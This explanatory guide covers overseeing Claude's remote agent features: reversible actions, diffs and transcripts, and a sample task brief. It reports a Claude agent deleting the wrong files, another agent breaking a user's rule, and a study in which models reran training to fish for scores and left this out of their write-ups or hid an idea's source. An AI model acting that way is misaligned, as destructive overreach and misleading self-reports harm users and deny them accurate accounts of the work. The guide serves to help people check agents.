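The account comes from Davidov's posts and a screenshot of Claude's admission, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes it as an allegation. The screenshot makes it fairly credible, but one case can't show how often Cowork deletes the wrong files. Davidov approved one deletion and lost something else, which shows a weakness of deletion prompts. Files can be lost during a step that looks like tidying up, especially when a script does several things at once.

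Anthropic recommends giving Claude a dedicated working folder and keeping backups of important files. For a task sent from a phone, it is better to put copies in that folder and leave the originals where Claude can't reach them.

### What the user can undo

The later a user finds a mistake, the more it matters whether they can reverse it.

| Claude's work | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|
| Edits to code with an earlier version in version control | Yes, by restoring that version |
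| Edits over work that nobody had saved there | Only if another copy exists |
| An unsent email or an unmerged pull request | Yes, by discarding it |
| Moved or renamed files | Usually, with a list of the old names and locations |
| Files or emails in the trash | Usually, for a limited time |
| Files that a shell command deleted or overwrote | Only from a backup or an older version |
| A sent message | Not reliably, since somebody may already have read it |
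| A leaked password or key | No, although the user can replace it |

Users can often change a request so that Claude stops one step earlier. For example, Claude can leave an email as a draft, or put unwanted files in a "To delete" folder for the user to check later. This takes the user a minute, and it means a wrong guess by Claude does very little harm.

Some tasks can't stop early, such as a message that has to go out while the user is on a flight. Anthropic recommends manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages or making purchases. This works only if the user can answer the prompt, so it is better for the user to schedule an important message by hand before leaving than to have Claude write and send it.

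### Checking the result

A push notification from Dispatch doesn't show whether the work is correct. In Remote Control, the user has to turn notifications on, and can also ask for one at a particular point, such as when the tests finish. An iPhone's Focus mode or an Android phone's battery settings can delay notifications, so not receiving one doesn't mean Claude is still working.

In the price list example, the child task's transcript would show which file Claude opened, so the user wouldn't have to check every number on the slides. Claude Code's desktop app can show transcripts at several levels of detail, and Anthropic recommends the Verbose level for finding out why Claude took a particular action.

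For code, the diff view shows which lines Claude changed in each file. The user can comment on individual lines and send the comments together, and Claude then revises the code and produces a new diff. The user can also type `/code-review` to have Claude look for problems in the changes. This is a useful extra check, but Claude could repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake when it reviews its own work.

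Remote Control also shows a diff on the phone, but its contents depend on the branch. On a separate branch with new commits (saved sets of changes), the diff covers everything since the branch split off. On the project's default branch, it shows only uncommitted edits, so it can be empty if Claude has already committed its work. A diff also can't show what Claude did outside the code, such as posting a message on Slack.

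In a follow-up message to the child task, "Which file did you take the prices from, and what is its date?" is a better question than "Did you use the right file?" because the user can check the answer.

### How far to trust Claude's own report

An agent's summary can be misleading even when each sentence is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen, and neither came close.

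Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or borrowed from existing work.

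GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had a similar problem. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, but didn't mention where the idea came from.

This was one difficult research task with a score to beat, so it can't show how often Claude misreports ordinary office work. But omissions are a particular problem in Dispatch, where a child task's result may also pass through the Dispatch agent. Either agent could leave out a warning before the user reads the summary. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of the models' research carefully. The transcript is a good place for Dispatch users to start, since the transcripts revealed the reruns.

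Agents sometimes report their own mistakes. Claude told Davidov about the deletion and named the command that caused it, which probably helped him act quickly. OpenClaw's agent also admitted breaking Yue's rule and promised not to do it again. Such a promise is unreliable unless somebody changes the agent's permissions or saved instructions, because the agent could lose it in the next compaction.

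### An example brief

Suppose someone wants Claude to list 40 receipts from a business trip while they travel home. Before leaving, they copy the receipts into a new folder and give Claude access to that folder only. They could then send this from their phone:

```text
Use only the folder "Receipts copy" on my desktop. It contains 40 receipts.

Make a spreadsheet in that folder with one row per receipt: file name, date, shop, currency and amount.

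Don't delete, move, rename or change any receipt. Don't send anything to anyone. If you can't finish without doing one of these, stop and tell me.

Do the first five receipts, send me the rows and wait for my reply before doing the rest.

When you finish, tell me the number of rows and the total for each currency. List any receipts you couldn't read or had to guess, and every file you created.
```

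The first paragraph limits the work to one folder and gives Claude the number of files to expect. If the folder holds only 37, Claude can tell that something is missing before it starts. The list of forbidden actions is short because it covers only what could cause harm in this task, and it comes with an instruction for what Claude should do if it gets stuck.

The pause after five receipts lets the user catch a repeated mistake early, such as swapping the day and the month. It also ends Claude's turn, so in a channel, a queued "stop" or correction can reach Claude before it processes the other 35 receipts.

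The brief can't enforce any of this. Claude could forget the ban on sending messages, as OpenClaw's agent forgot Yue's instruction, so the user should also block the email connector's sending tool. Working on copies protects the originals only if Claude can't reach them, which is another reason to turn off computer use for this task.

The user can check that the final report has 40 rows for the 40 receipts, and use each file name to find the matching receipt. Spot checks also help, but they can miss many errors. If four of the 40 rows are wrong, checking five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one, and checking ten has a 70% chance. If the user paid for everything with one card, comparing the totals with the card statement is quicker and would reveal most wrong amounts, though it wouldn't catch a wrong date.
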